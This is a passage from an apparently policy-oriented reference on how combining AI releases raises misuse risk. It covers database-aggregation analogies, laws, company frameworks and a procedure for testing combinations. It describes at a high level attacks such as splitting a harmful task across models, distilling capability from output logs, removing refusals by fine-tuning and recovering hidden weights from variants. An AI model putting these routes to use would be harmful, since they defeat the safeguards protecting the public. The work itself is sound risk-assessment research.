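Separating log probabilities from logit bias broke some ordinary software. The developer who reported OpenAI's change had been adding a bias of 100 to chosen words so that the API would report probabilities for those words only, which is useful for comparing a few permitted answers. Carlini and colleagues list other uses for logit bias, such as making a model follow a fixed format or imitating fine-tuning. Imitating fine-tuning this way resembles the arithmetic in the previous section that adds a small model's training to a large one, so removing logit bias would make both helpful and harmful uses of that method harder with a hosted model.

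Losing log probabilities altogether affects more people. Google added them to Gemini on its cloud platform in July 2025, and *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (Dong, 2025) presented them as a way to build more reliable applications. Less than a year later, a developer reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that a classifier's requests for them, which had previously worked, now failed. Without log probabilities, software can't easily distinguish a confident classification from a near guess. The developer can ask the model to state its confidence, but the figure may be unreliable, or repeat the question many times, which costs money.

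Outside auditors also lose a tool. Finlayson and colleagues showed that the space in which a model's outputs lie works like a signature. If the scores change but the space doesn't, the provider may have altered a hidden instruction or retrained only part of the model. If the space changes too, the provider has probably retrained or replaced the whole model. Customers could use this to detect unannounced updates, or to catch a company secretly reselling an open model in breach of its licence. The researchers therefore saw the leak as more of a benefit than a fault and recommended no change to the APIs.

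On present evidence they have a reasonable case for log probabilities and logit bias, since the extracted layer has no known harmful use. The case is weaker for fine-tuning, which can remove a model's refusals, though many people relied on it for harmless work. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026) reports that hundreds of Microsoft's customers had processed trillions of tokens with fine-tuned versions of those two models. One user in *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal* fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write fictional characters because instructions and reference documents were not enough to keep a personality consistent.

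Some of these customers may manage with a newer model and better instructions. Others will probably turn to open-weight models. If they train those on their own computers, no provider will check the data, test the result or notice if training on harmless data has weakened the model's refusals.

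## Which database results carry over to AI models

Database research is most useful when an attacker wants a fixed fact about a model, such as a passage the developer removed or the weights of a hidden layer. It is less useful when the attacker wants an ability, such as writing malware. The table matches each way of combining AI releases with the closest database problem.

| What the attacker does | Closest database problem | Where the match is loose |
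|---|---|---|
| Divides a task between models | Data association (harmless items become sensitive once linked) | The attacker makes the link, so the owner has no third table to lock |
| Adds up one model's answers | Inference channel | Answers are free text, and nobody has a full list of forbidden conclusions |
| Spreads questions over several accounts | Collusion | Close, but several companies may each hold part of the history |
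| Trains a model on an output log | Reconstructing a database from its answers | The student gains a general skill and may apply it beyond the log |
| Compares two checkpoints | Subtracting one total from another | Close for private text; for a skill, the earlier weights are often enough |
| Recovers a secret base model from its variants | Cardinal aggregation | Close, and the developer can test how many variants are too many |
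| Merges several models' weights | Cardinal aggregation | Adding more models can make the result worse |
| Combines log probabilities with logit bias | Tracker | Very close, since the customer subtracts a known quantity |
| Fine-tunes a hosted model | None | A database user reads records but doesn't retrain the system guarding them |

Database results carry over most closely when the attacker calculates something that already exists. Subtraction works on a model's scores for the same reason that it worked on Dodd's salary. The results are harder to extend to a skill, but several general warnings from database research still apply.

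### Warnings that still apply

A developer can't certify a collection as safe by checking its items one at a time. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves this for AI systems with a small example in which anyone who has capabilities 1 and 2 automatically gains capability 3, which is forbidden. An agent with only capability 1 or only capability 2 is safe, but together the two agents gain capability 3. The failure depends on a step that requires two capabilities at once. If every step required only one, two safe agents would remain safe together.

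Such steps are common in ordinary work. Spera examined 900 recorded tasks in which AI agents used several tools, and 42.6% contained at least one such step. These tasks came from general benchmarks, so the figure doesn't measure how often an attacker could divide a dangerous task.

Spera proposes listing the smallest dangerous sets of capabilities and checking whether a group of agents has every capability in any one of them. This resembles Lin's method for databases, except that a computer derives the list from rules about how capabilities combine. Spera states that deciding whether a given set belongs on the list is coNP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. This appears to be a mistake, because one can quickly check the set and then check it again with each item removed. The obstacle is instead the length of the list. An attack with ten stages and two interchangeable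 tools for each has 2^10 = 1,024 smallest dangerous sets.

The analysis also requires knowing every rule, because one missing rule can make a dangerous set look safe. The closed-world assumption causes the same problem by leaving out any inference that relies on outside knowledge. A developer makes the same assumption if it lets testers use only its own models, because real users can combine them with any other company's.

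Limits on individuals fail when people pool what they obtain, and with open weights they can do this without planning to. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts possible misusers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and the developer Z.AI, also known as Zhipu. It notes that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards once and publish the result for ordinary users to download. A test of what ordinary users can do by themselves would miss this route to misuse.

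The history of releases matters too. Ashby and colleagues note that a user can learn from data that change or disappear, and attackers did this by comparing models from before and after unlearning. A database may also have to refuse a query because of answers it has already given. In the first section's invented example, artifacts A and B each pass the safety test but fail together, so a developer could safely release either one but not both. If different companies own them, a rule based on the combined risk would favour whichever company released first.

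### Where the comparison breaks down

A database secret is usually a definite fact that an attacker can know exactly, such as Dodd's $15,000 salary. US intelligence law assumes the same kind of information. In *The Collection Fallacy*, Feldman (2026) describes its rules as written for filing cabinets and databases, where officials can tag, retrieve and delete separate items. Feldman argues that AI models don't fit these rules because they learn patterns and don't store records. This contrast is a little overstated, since researchers have recovered removed passages word for word from some models. It is more convincing for skills, because a developer can't find one entry in the weights that contains the ability to write malware and label it HIGH.

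Skills also come in degrees. In the vulnerable-code experiment, Claude 3 Opus helped one weak model a lot and another only a little. Spera's basic model treats every capability as present or absent, so it can't represent that difference without an arbitrary cut-off. The attacker's own skill, money and equipment also matter. Learning Dodd's salary takes only reading it, but an attacker with a correct description of a laboratory procedure may still be unable to carry it out.

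The army's troop list is the database example most like a skill, because no single record contained the fighting strength the army wanted to hide. Database researchers had made less progress on protecting such lists than on hiding links between items, so their results help least with dangerous capabilities.

Most database controls depend on one owner who sees every question and can refuse the next answer. Many developers release AI models, and none of them sees all the uses. Their situation is closer to that of the two hospitals that published records separately. If both hospitals had used differential privacy, each could have limited its own contribution to the combined leak without consulting the other. AI developers have no equivalent method for limiting capability.

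Open weights are more like published census tables than a database that answers questions, because the publisher can't audit what people do with them after release. Weights allow more than tables do, because anyone who has them can run them to produce text and software that no release contained.

Further calculation on a database's answers can't reveal more about a secret than the answers already contain. Under differential privacy, the privacy loss stays at or below ε whatever someone computes from a private answer, as long as they don't go back to the data. Capability has no such limit, because an attacker can download a model and improve it by trial and error without any further release. So C(S), the best success rate an actor can reach with release set S, can rise while S stays the same, for instance because computing becomes cheaper. It can also fall when software makers fix the flaws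 that an attack relied on, whereas a secret stays known once it is out.

Combining models can also give a worse result than using the best one alone, as some of the merges did. C(S) stays the same but is harder to measure, because a tester who sees no gain may have chosen a poor way to combine the models.

### Why capability has no ε

A database owner can use ε to prove a limit on the total leak without anticipating every attack or knowing what the attacker already knows. No accepted measure of dangerous capability allows a similar proof.

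The leakage limit proposed by Glukhov and colleagues comes closest to a database-style guarantee for AI models. They hoped it would change AI safety as differential privacy had changed data protection. But it covers only the answers to listed questions, and only for attackers who hold the beliefs it assumes. Knowing an answer is also different from being able to complete a task, and the limit offers no protection once people have downloaded a model's weights.

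Testing each artifact separately and adding the scores can underestimate an actor's chance of success with all of them. In the example of A and B, where the actor has no chance of success unaided, the scores add up to 5 + 10 = 15%, but the actor's chance with both is 40%.

A developer could instead score an artifact by the most it could ever add:

g(a) = the largest value of C(S with a added) − C(S), over every possible set S

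These scores do give a limit. If developers release the artifacts one at a time, each release raises the success rate by at most that artifact's score. Therefore:

C(S) ≤ C(no artifacts) + the sum of g(a) for every a in S

If A and B were the only artifacts, g(A) would be 30 points, because A adds 30 once B is available, and g(B) would be 35. Their sum is 65 points, which is safely above 40. But the real calculation would have to cover every model that anyone might release. Almost any useful artifact could be the last component needed for some task, so its score could approach 100 points, and a budget based on such scores would permit almost no releases.

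A practical measure has to be narrower. It would specify the harmful task, what counts as success, the actor's skill and resources, and the other artifacts available, including ones likely to appear soon. Testers would then search for the best way to use them all together.

Even this would give a lower bound, whereas ε gives an upper bound. If testers reach 40%, a real attacker can reach at least 40%, and a more inventive one might reach 60%. Simulating attacks that alter the weights, as Tse and colleagues recommend, gives a better lower bound on what an attacker could do, not the tighter upper bound they describe, because nobody can try every attack. A developer can add a safety margin, but no theorem determines how large it should be.

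### Should only added harm count?

Kapoor and Bommasani argue that an assessor should count only the harm that a release adds, which they call its marginal risk. In their six-step framework, the assessor names the threat, describes the existing risk and the existing defences, looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily society could defend against it, and states the uncertainties. They applied it to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six.

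This is a strong objection to careless claims about combinations. Suppose a new model and an old one together succeed at a harmful task 40% of the time. If two older models together already did equally well, withholding the new one would achieve nothing. And once existing artifacts exceeded a fixed limit on C(S), the limit would forbid every later release, including ones that added no risk.

A measure of added harm needs a stable baseline, or small increases can build up unnoticed. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) concludes that companies or regulators must first decide how much risk is tolerable. It also notes that better defences could keep the added risk low even as models improve.

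Whether a model appears to add risk can depend on which models it is compared with. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes OpenAI's tests of its open-weight gpt-oss-120b before release in August 2025. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, so gpt-oss-120b added little compared with them. But when several similar models come out, each can look harmless beside the others, even if the first one raised the risk considerably. The closed model is also a poor baseline, because it may refuse requests that an altered open model would answer.

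A sensible assessment therefore needs both the total risk, to judge whether the situation is dangerous, and the risk this release adds, to judge whether withholding it would help. Kapoor and Bommasani acknowledge that their framework doesn't weigh benefits against risks, cover unforeseen threats or get developers to coordinate. The lack of coordination is especially serious for combinations, because a developer can't estimate how much risk its model adds without knowing what others are about to release.

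### Can a model be safe or unsafe by itself?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised a more basic objection in *AI safety is not a model property* (AI Snake Oil, March 2024). They argued that, with a few exceptions, nobody can judge whether a model is safe without knowing how and where people will use it. A phishing email, for example, is an ordinary email whose harm comes from the attachment or linked web page, which the model has no access to. To avoid ever helping with phishing, a model would have to refuse to write emails. They concluded that the main defences against misuse should be outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

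If a model can't be unsafe independently of its context of use, neither can a set of models. The definition of C(S) partly accounts for this by specifying a task, an actor and a budget. Similarly, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) explain in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that safety engineers traditionally assess a system in its context of use, for example a self-driving car on particular roads, at particular speeds and in particular weather. The developer of a general-purpose model can't list every use like this, but it can choose a few serious threats and describe each in detail.

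The model matters as well as the context, because a better release set can raise the success rate even when the attacker, the target and the defences stay the same. Cullen O'Keefe replied to the essay in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, arguing that some safety measures work best in the model and others in the surrounding system. For open weights, changes to the model and its training are almost the only measures the developer controls.

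Narayanan and Kapoor did see one possible advantage in closed models. A company can review an account's whole history, which may include hundreds of requests, and this is easier than judging each request as it arrives. The argument supports stateful monitoring, but it is weaker when attackers can spread requests over accounts the company can't connect.

They also warned that developers have little incentive to look for misuse they can't prevent, because a developer that found some would have to admit to knowingly releasing a model people could use for harm. They preferred outside testers. The incentive is probably even weaker for combinations, because the danger a developer finds may depend on a rival's model.

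### Could this reasoning justify withholding everything?

US government agencies have long used the "mosaic theory" to keep harmless-looking records secret, arguing that an enemy could piece them together with other information. David Pozen studied the theory's use in disputes under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. In the abstract of his 2005 article, reproduced in FreeGovInfo's *New paper on “The Mosaic Theory”*, he accepts the theory as "essentially valid" but criticises agencies for applying it in ways that nobody could disprove.

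In the WNYC Studios interview *Sum of its parts*, Pozen said the mosaic argument could extend to "pretty much anything". His worst example was *North Jersey Media v. Ashcroft*, in which the government closed a whole category of deportation hearings without considering them individually. The court accepted this even though it said it could not see the mosaic. At the time of the interview, only one requester had defeated a mosaic claim in a freedom of information case. That requester, a reporter named Gerstein, had asked for summary statistics on search warrants that let the FBI delay telling the target. The court in that case analysed the government's claim for itself, found it too weak and ordered the release.

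The score g(a) has the same flaw as the mosaic theory. It counts every combination that might ever exist, so it can rule out almost any useful model. Jaffer observes in *The Mosaic Theory* (2010) that the theory is uncontroversial as a statement of fact, but people usually offer it as an argument. Similarly, the fact that some releases combine dangerously isn't enough to justify withholding a particular one.

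A developer that wants to withhold an artifact for this reason should name the harmful task, the actor and the other artifacts involved. Ashby and colleagues similarly argued that before restricting its telephone book, the intelligence agency needed to know whether it was protecting the number of staff, particular employees or special skills. An AI developer can also measure the composition gain. If the combination does no better than the best single artifact, the developer has a weak case for withholding the artifact unless it can explain why a different attack would work.

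Requiring a measured gain also has a drawback, because nobody can recall open weights and the most dangerous model to combine with a release may not exist yet. A forecast based on evidence can be a good reason for delay. The chemistry experiment, for example, is a reason to expect next year's output logs to be more useful than today's. But if it were enough to claim that some future model might supply the missing piece, every release could be delayed indefinitely.

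Publishing the evidence may also be dangerous, since it could show attackers which artifacts to combine. An independent evaluator could instead examine a developer's test results in private, as judges can with secret documents. This check is particularly important when the developer sells access to the model, because the developer then has a commercial reason to withhold the weights.

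## What laws and company policies say about combined releases

Few rules require AI developers to look for dangerous combinations of releases. Most require them to assess one model at a time, though some allow them to consider other releases. The table compares what the main government instruments assess, whether they count artifacts that are already available, and what leads to a new assessment.

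| Instrument | What it assesses | Counts artifacts already available? | What leads to a new assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 13526 | A compilation of government information | Yes | An official's decision |
| EU code of practice | One model, though a report may cover several | Partly, as a source of risk | A release, a material change, or six months passing for the most capable models |
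| California's SB 53 | One frontier model | Not explicitly | A new or substantially modified model |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | One frontier model | Not explicitly | Largely as in California |
| H.R. 8283 (a US bill) | Foreign companies' collection of model outputs | No | Routine reviews, with yearly reports for three years |
| US export directive of June 2026 | Two named models | No | Nothing specified |

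### Classification by compilation

The clearest rule on combining information concerns US government secrets. Section 1.7(e) of the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals "an additional association or relationship" that meets the usual standards for classification and that the individual items don't already reveal.

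These conditions closely match this reference's definition of an unsafe combination, in which the whole set crosses a threshold that no single item does. The number of items alone doesn't satisfy them, so the army could not classify its troop list by relying on a limit of five records. It would have to point to what the list reveals, such as the army's fighting strength. A NASA regulation under the order, *Compilation* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), defines a compilation as an aggregate of "pre-existing unclassified items", so earlier publications count toward one.

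Under the rule, an official who finds that both conditions hold "may" classify the compilation but doesn't have to. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the US Navy told its classifiers to consider the rule when updating their guides because it sent and stored large volumes of data on both unclassified and classified systems. The Navy gave that instruction under an earlier order with the same two conditions. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1* still listed the 2009 order as the governing one in January 2025, and NASA's regulation was still in force that May.

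According to a chapter on compilations hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, classifying the government's compilation of public items may protect nothing, because an adversary can collect the same items and compile them too. This objection applies equally to open weights. The rule is most useful before the last item comes out, when an agency can still withhold it. It doesn't give officials a general power over AI models, because the order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls.

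### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Providers can show they meet these duties by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), but the duties apply whether or not they sign the code. The European Commission says the code's Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to these few providers.

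The chapter treats a model and its later versions as one model throughout its life. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must identify its systemic risks, test for them and decide whether they are acceptable. A single report may cover several models if nobody could understand the assessment of one without the others. A joint report would suit a family of related checkpoints, but the code does not require one.

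The code treats other developers' models as a possible source of risk, listing interactions with other AI models, along with access to tools, among the factors to consider. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin reads the code as requiring developers to consider more than the model in isolation, including forecasts of computing use and algorithmic efficiency. A signatory could meet this requirement by discussing another company's model in a written scenario, and the code does not require it to test the two models together.

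After release, a signatory must update its report if it has reason to believe that its grounds for accepting the risk no longer hold. The code's examples include a material change in the model's capabilities or use, a serious incident, and developments that make the earlier assessment inaccurate. A rival's release could be such a development. If a new open-weight model could turn a hosted model's harmless answers into a working attack, the hosted model's original assessment would be out of date, but its provider would have to notice. Signatories must also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

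One exception is for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must normally have been through the full process already, and the signatory must know enough about it to make the comparison. The new model qualifies if it meets three conditions:

- The signatory foresees no materially different way for it to cause a systemic risk.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
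- It has no other known difference, for instance in its design or safeguards, that would be likely to increase the risk.

The developer of a qualifying model can skip independent external evaluation. It may also be exempt from publishing summaries of its safety documents, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

This test compares models in pairs, so it can miss a danger that depends on the number of models released. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a secret base model with LoRA and releases eight variants, all with the same benchmark scores. Each variant could qualify under the test, even though the eight together might let someone recover the base model's weights. The first condition would catch the problem only if the developer had thought of weight recovery as a route to harm.

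Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a downstream modifier, meaning someone who alters another provider's model, generally becomes a provider in their own right if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. Training a student model on a log rarely uses that much.

The chemistry experiment described earlier is an example. Its main student had 70 billion parameters, and Meta had trained that model on about 15 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter for each token. If each of the 5,000 chemistry answers was 1,000 tokens long, the calculation is:

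original training: 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

fine-tuning: 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.1 × 10¹⁸ operations

A third of the original figure is 2.1 × 10²⁴, a million times what the fine-tuning needed. The attacker would still break other laws by using the student to build a weapon, but the fine-tuning alone would not make anyone responsible under the AI Act for assessing the new model.

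### California and New York

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning and other material changes. The largest developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. According to Mayer Brown (2025), the framework must explain how the developer assesses its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house, and when the developer will revise the framework. The law lets the developer decide how much risk is acceptable.

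Frontier developers of any size must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (quoted in Goodwin, 2025). A smaller model distilled from a frontier model may be too small to count as one. Developers do not have to publish a new report when a rival releases a model or when an output log is published.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk does address combinations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve certain conduct by the model, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. The definition excludes harm that a model causes "in combination with other software" if the model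 did not materially contribute to that harm.

A model that contributes materially is therefore not excused because the attacker also used another model. It is less clear how this applies to a task divided between models. The help that Claude 3 Opus gave Llama 2 70B in the vulnerable-code experiment looks like a material contribution. But if a model answered only harmless questions, its developer could argue that it never gave expert-level help with a weapon.

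Another exclusion covers information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore disregard information already in a textbook, but not information available only from a rival's AI model. An ordinary marginal-risk test would let the developer disregard both.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025, originally went further than California's law. Its definition of "frontier model" included models made by distilling another frontier model. According to A&O Shearman, this applied if the distilled model cost more than $5 million in computing. The definition would have covered a student model that gained a capability from its teacher, even if the student used far less than 10²⁶ operations.

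An amendment signed in March 2026 removed that part. The law now follows California's definition and applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Even the original law would have missed many dangerous student models, because training one on a few thousand answers costs far less than $5 million. The original also applied only to developers that had already spent over $100 million on computing.

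Congress may replace both states' rules. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. The government could use the blocking power against a dangerous combination, but only if the assessment behind the decision covered more than the new model.

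### US proposals on distillation

The campaigns to collect outputs from American models have prompted several federal proposals. The most detailed is a U.S. House bill, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283). It defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The definition applies only if the collector bypassed access controls, used false credentials or broke terms that forbid training on the outputs.

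The bill lets officials infer the purpose of a collection from all the circumstances, including the volume and timing of the questions, whether they concentrate on particular capabilities, and whether several accounts acted together. This is a form of aggregation, because questions that look ordinary one at a time can prove an attack when officials consider them together. But officials would be judging the collector's conduct, and the bill doesn't require anyone to measure how dangerous the resulting student model is.

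The version introduced in April 2026 separates duties from powers as follows:

| Step | Required or allowed |
|---|---|
| Assess which foreign companies are responsible, within 180 days | Required |
| Publish a list of attackers | Required |
| Decide whether to put attackers on the Entity List, which restricts exports to them | A decision is required, but not a listing |
| Freeze attackers' property in the United States | Allowed |
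| Share evidence of attacks with the government | Voluntary for AI companies |

That version of the bill required officials to make the Entity List decision within 210 days, but its wording covered only attacks after the first assessment. If the assessment took the full 180 days, only 30 days of attacks would count. The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the bill before approving it, so this may have changed.

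The bill also has gaps. It covers only closed models with American owners. Its definition refers to querying a model, so a company that bought an old log from a proxy service might not be covered, though the service itself could be punished for selling access through fraudulent accounts. Customers who train models within the provider's terms are exempt, no matter how capable those models become.

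The committee vote on the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026 (H.R. 8283) was 43 to 0 (The Lobby, 2026) and took place on 22 April (Congressional Budget Office, 2026). The bill had not become law by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it to give the United States more time to develop AI safely. The Center for Data Innovation (2026) supports action against large-scale copying, partly because distilled models may lose their safeguards, but wants the bill changed so that it doesn't discourage legitimate research.

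Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that the White House issued a memorandum on distillation the day after the committee vote. But by mid-October, the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

A separate House bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have the US standards agency NIST write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation attacks. Johnson (2026) points out in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that NIST would first have to define these attacks and distinguish them from the ordinary sharing that helps open-model developers.

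### Export controls on weights and access

In January 2025 the Biden administration created a short-lived export control category, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of certain advanced closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises the rule for exempting any model whose weights were public. The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, so the government considered other developers' releases only as a reason to relax the control.

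The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) completed the withdrawal in November 2026 and noted that the government had never enforced the rule. The document also restricts the supply of advanced chips to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies from China and certain other countries. These restrictions could reduce what an actor can do with a release set without changing its contents.

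Even without a general category for weights, the government can act against a particular company. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. HSF Kramer (2026) describes Fable as essentially Mythos with safeguards for public use, and links the order to reports that people could get around those safeguards. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic shut down both models worldwide because it couldn't check every user's nationality in real time.

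The order named both models, so it treated two releases from one source together. But it was apparently issued because of a weakness in Fable alone. Anyone who defeated Fable's safeguards would have had most of what Mythos offered, without combining Fable with anything else.

The order also raised the legal question of whether using a hosted model counts as exporting it. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably does not, because users receive answers, not the weights or source code. According to the essay, the government will probably respond with an aggregation argument: one answer may not transfer the technology, but distillation could transfer it through a very large number of answers.

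The essay replies that export rules already allow a similar risk. Programmers can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet giving that version to a foreign national in the United States is not an export. Recovering source code this way is slow and difficult, and the essay considers distillation comparable. Distillation can be easier than that, since some of the chemistry tasks needed only about 500 answers. But a student model trained this way gains a skill without recovering the teacher's weights, so the legal objection may still hold. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June.

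The government soon eased the restriction for selected users. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes this authorisation for specific trusted partners as part of an unprecedented extension of export controls to AI models and access to them. Anthropic has since released newer versions of Mythos and Fable. Khawam argues that export controls can also help with open-weight models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

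### Company frameworks

Developers' safety frameworks specify in more detail than the laws when a model must be assessed, but they change often, so the version matters. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers every frontier model the company plans to deploy. It also requires OpenAI to reassess an existing model if the company allows fine-tuning, releases the weights or adds a major feature that makes the earlier assessment unreliable. A distilled model or small update is also covered if its capabilities rise unexpectedly. These rules account for the different risks of artifacts produced from the same model.

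For biological and chemical weapons, that version of the framework measures how much a model would help a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. This fixed baseline prevents a series of small increases from going unnoticed. But it leaves out AI models released since then, so the test wouldn't show what an attacker could do by combining a new model with a 2026 open-weight model.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 called for a full assessment when a new model was notably more capable than the last one assessed, measured partly by a fourfold rise in effective computing power, which is the amount of computation adjusted for better training methods. Six months' accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods also triggered an assessment, which could catch a model that had become more dangerous without new weights. A rewritten policy in February 2026 added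 regular reports on the overall risk from Anthropic's models, and these could be a natural place to discuss combinations.

In their 2025 policies, both companies reserved the right to lower their safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI set conditions for this, including that it must not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Neither policy had an equally explicit rule for strengthening safeguards when a rival's model made a combination of models more dangerous.

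Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 sets critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. If a model reaches such a level for misuse, the company must approve a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before general release. The company can revise the case after later testing or if its view of the threat changes. Here too, the company assesses each model individually, though a safety case could discuss others.

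The framework that Concordia AI wrote with the open-weight developer Z.AI deals better with what happens after release, because it recommends testing altered versions of a model. A developer that followed it would learn more about what altered versions of its weights could do, but not necessarily what they could do when used alongside another company's output log or hosted model.

Companies have acted most directly on combinations of their own models. OpenAI stops its older models from reading newer models' reasoning traces, and Zhou reports that Anthropic has strengthened the separation between its models for a similar purpose. Each company can do this alone because it controls the models involved.

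### Models for vetted users

Several programmes in 2026 have limited the strongest models, or their least restricted versions, to selected users. They include the early releases of Mythos and GPT‑5.6 Sol described in the first section; OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, for verified security professionals; and GPT-Rosalind, a life-science model for qualified organisations. The government also helped choose the users of Mythos. Tech Policy Press quotes a Commerce Department letter that let Anthropic provide Mythos 5, without a licence, to organisations on an attached list, including their foreign employees.

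These programmes mainly control who has access and for what work. The Commerce letter names the model and the permitted organisations, but sets no conditions on which other models those organisations use. That is reasonable if the vetting works, because a hospital's security team, for example, needs to combine a strong model with its own tools, and restricting those tools would defeat the purpose of the access.

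Vetting is less effective once a restricted model's outputs leave the approved group. An employee could share answers that help an outsider's weaker model, or a company could publish a dataset containing them. The outsider's release set would then include part of the restricted model's work, even though the outsider never passed a check. A programme can address this by limiting what users may publish or use for training, as well as checking their identity.

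OpenAI mentioned combinations with other tools when it announced GPT‑5.6. A phased release gives a company time to notice such combinations, but it doesn't commit the company to testing particular combinations before widening access. Outsiders may also be unable to judge some of the safeguards. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the administration was developing secret safety measures with AI companies, while members of Congress criticised its approach as "ad-hoc".

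## Testing and releasing models as a set

Developers have to test for unsafe combinations to catch them before release, but most developers of open-weight models don't yet test even single models in ways that suit open release. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, proposed four criteria for such testing and reviewed 37 model families from 2025 and early 2026. Only one family met all four criteria, and most met none.

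### An assessment procedure

The definition of composition gain suggests a procedure with six steps:

1. List the artifacts an actor could use, including other developers' models, fine-tuning services and output logs, and any likely to appear soon.
2. Choose a harmful task and a danger threshold, and fix the actor's skill, money and time.
3. Measure the actor's success with no artifact and with each artifact alone. For open weights, train away the refusals first.
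4. Choose which combinations to test.
5. Test each combination on the same budget, and work out the composition gain.
6. Repeat the affected tests when an artifact appears or changes.

The list should include what companies sell as well as what they publish. In late 2025, Google was offering both the weights of its smaller Gemma models and fine-tuning of its hosted Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning* (2025). The list should also include altered models that third parties have published.

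Testers have to give single models and combinations the same budget. Brown and colleagues allowed each attack twelve calls to the frontier model per task. If a pair had twelve attempts and a single model had one, some of the pair's apparent gain would come from the extra attempts.

The choice of tasks also affects the result. Brown and colleagues' selected biology questions are good for comparing attacks and defences, but they exaggerate the overall danger because they leave out tasks where combining models makes no difference. To estimate C(S), testers need tasks that represent the whole harmful project.

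### Which combinations to test

Ten artifacts form 45 pairs (10 × 9 / 2) and 1,023 non-empty sets (2^10 − 1). If each test cost $10,000, testing every pair would cost $450,000 and testing every set more than $10 million.

Testers can save effort by starting with all ten artifacts together. C(S) can't fall when S grows, so if the actor can't reach the threshold with all ten, no smaller set is dangerous for that actor either. A perfect test with that result would settle all 1,023 cases. But testers may miss the best way to use ten artifacts at once, so they should also try the most promising pairs separately.

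Jones and colleagues point out that an adversary gains from combining models whose strengths are different but complementary. A developer can find such pairs by writing down what each artifact lacks. In this invented example, the task needs specialist knowledge, planning and a willingness to do harmful steps:

| Artifact | Knowledge | Planning | Willing to do harmful steps? | Can the actor train it? |
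|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted frontier model | Strong | Strong | No | No |
| General open-weight model | Weak | Fair | Yes, once altered | Yes |
| Small open specialist | Strong | Weak | Yes, once altered | Yes |
| Output log | Strong | None | Nothing to run | No, but it can train others |

The general open model lacks knowledge that each of the other three could supply, so testing starts with those three pairs. The hosted model and the log are a poor pair to test, since neither will carry out the harmful steps and the actor can't train the hosted model on the log.

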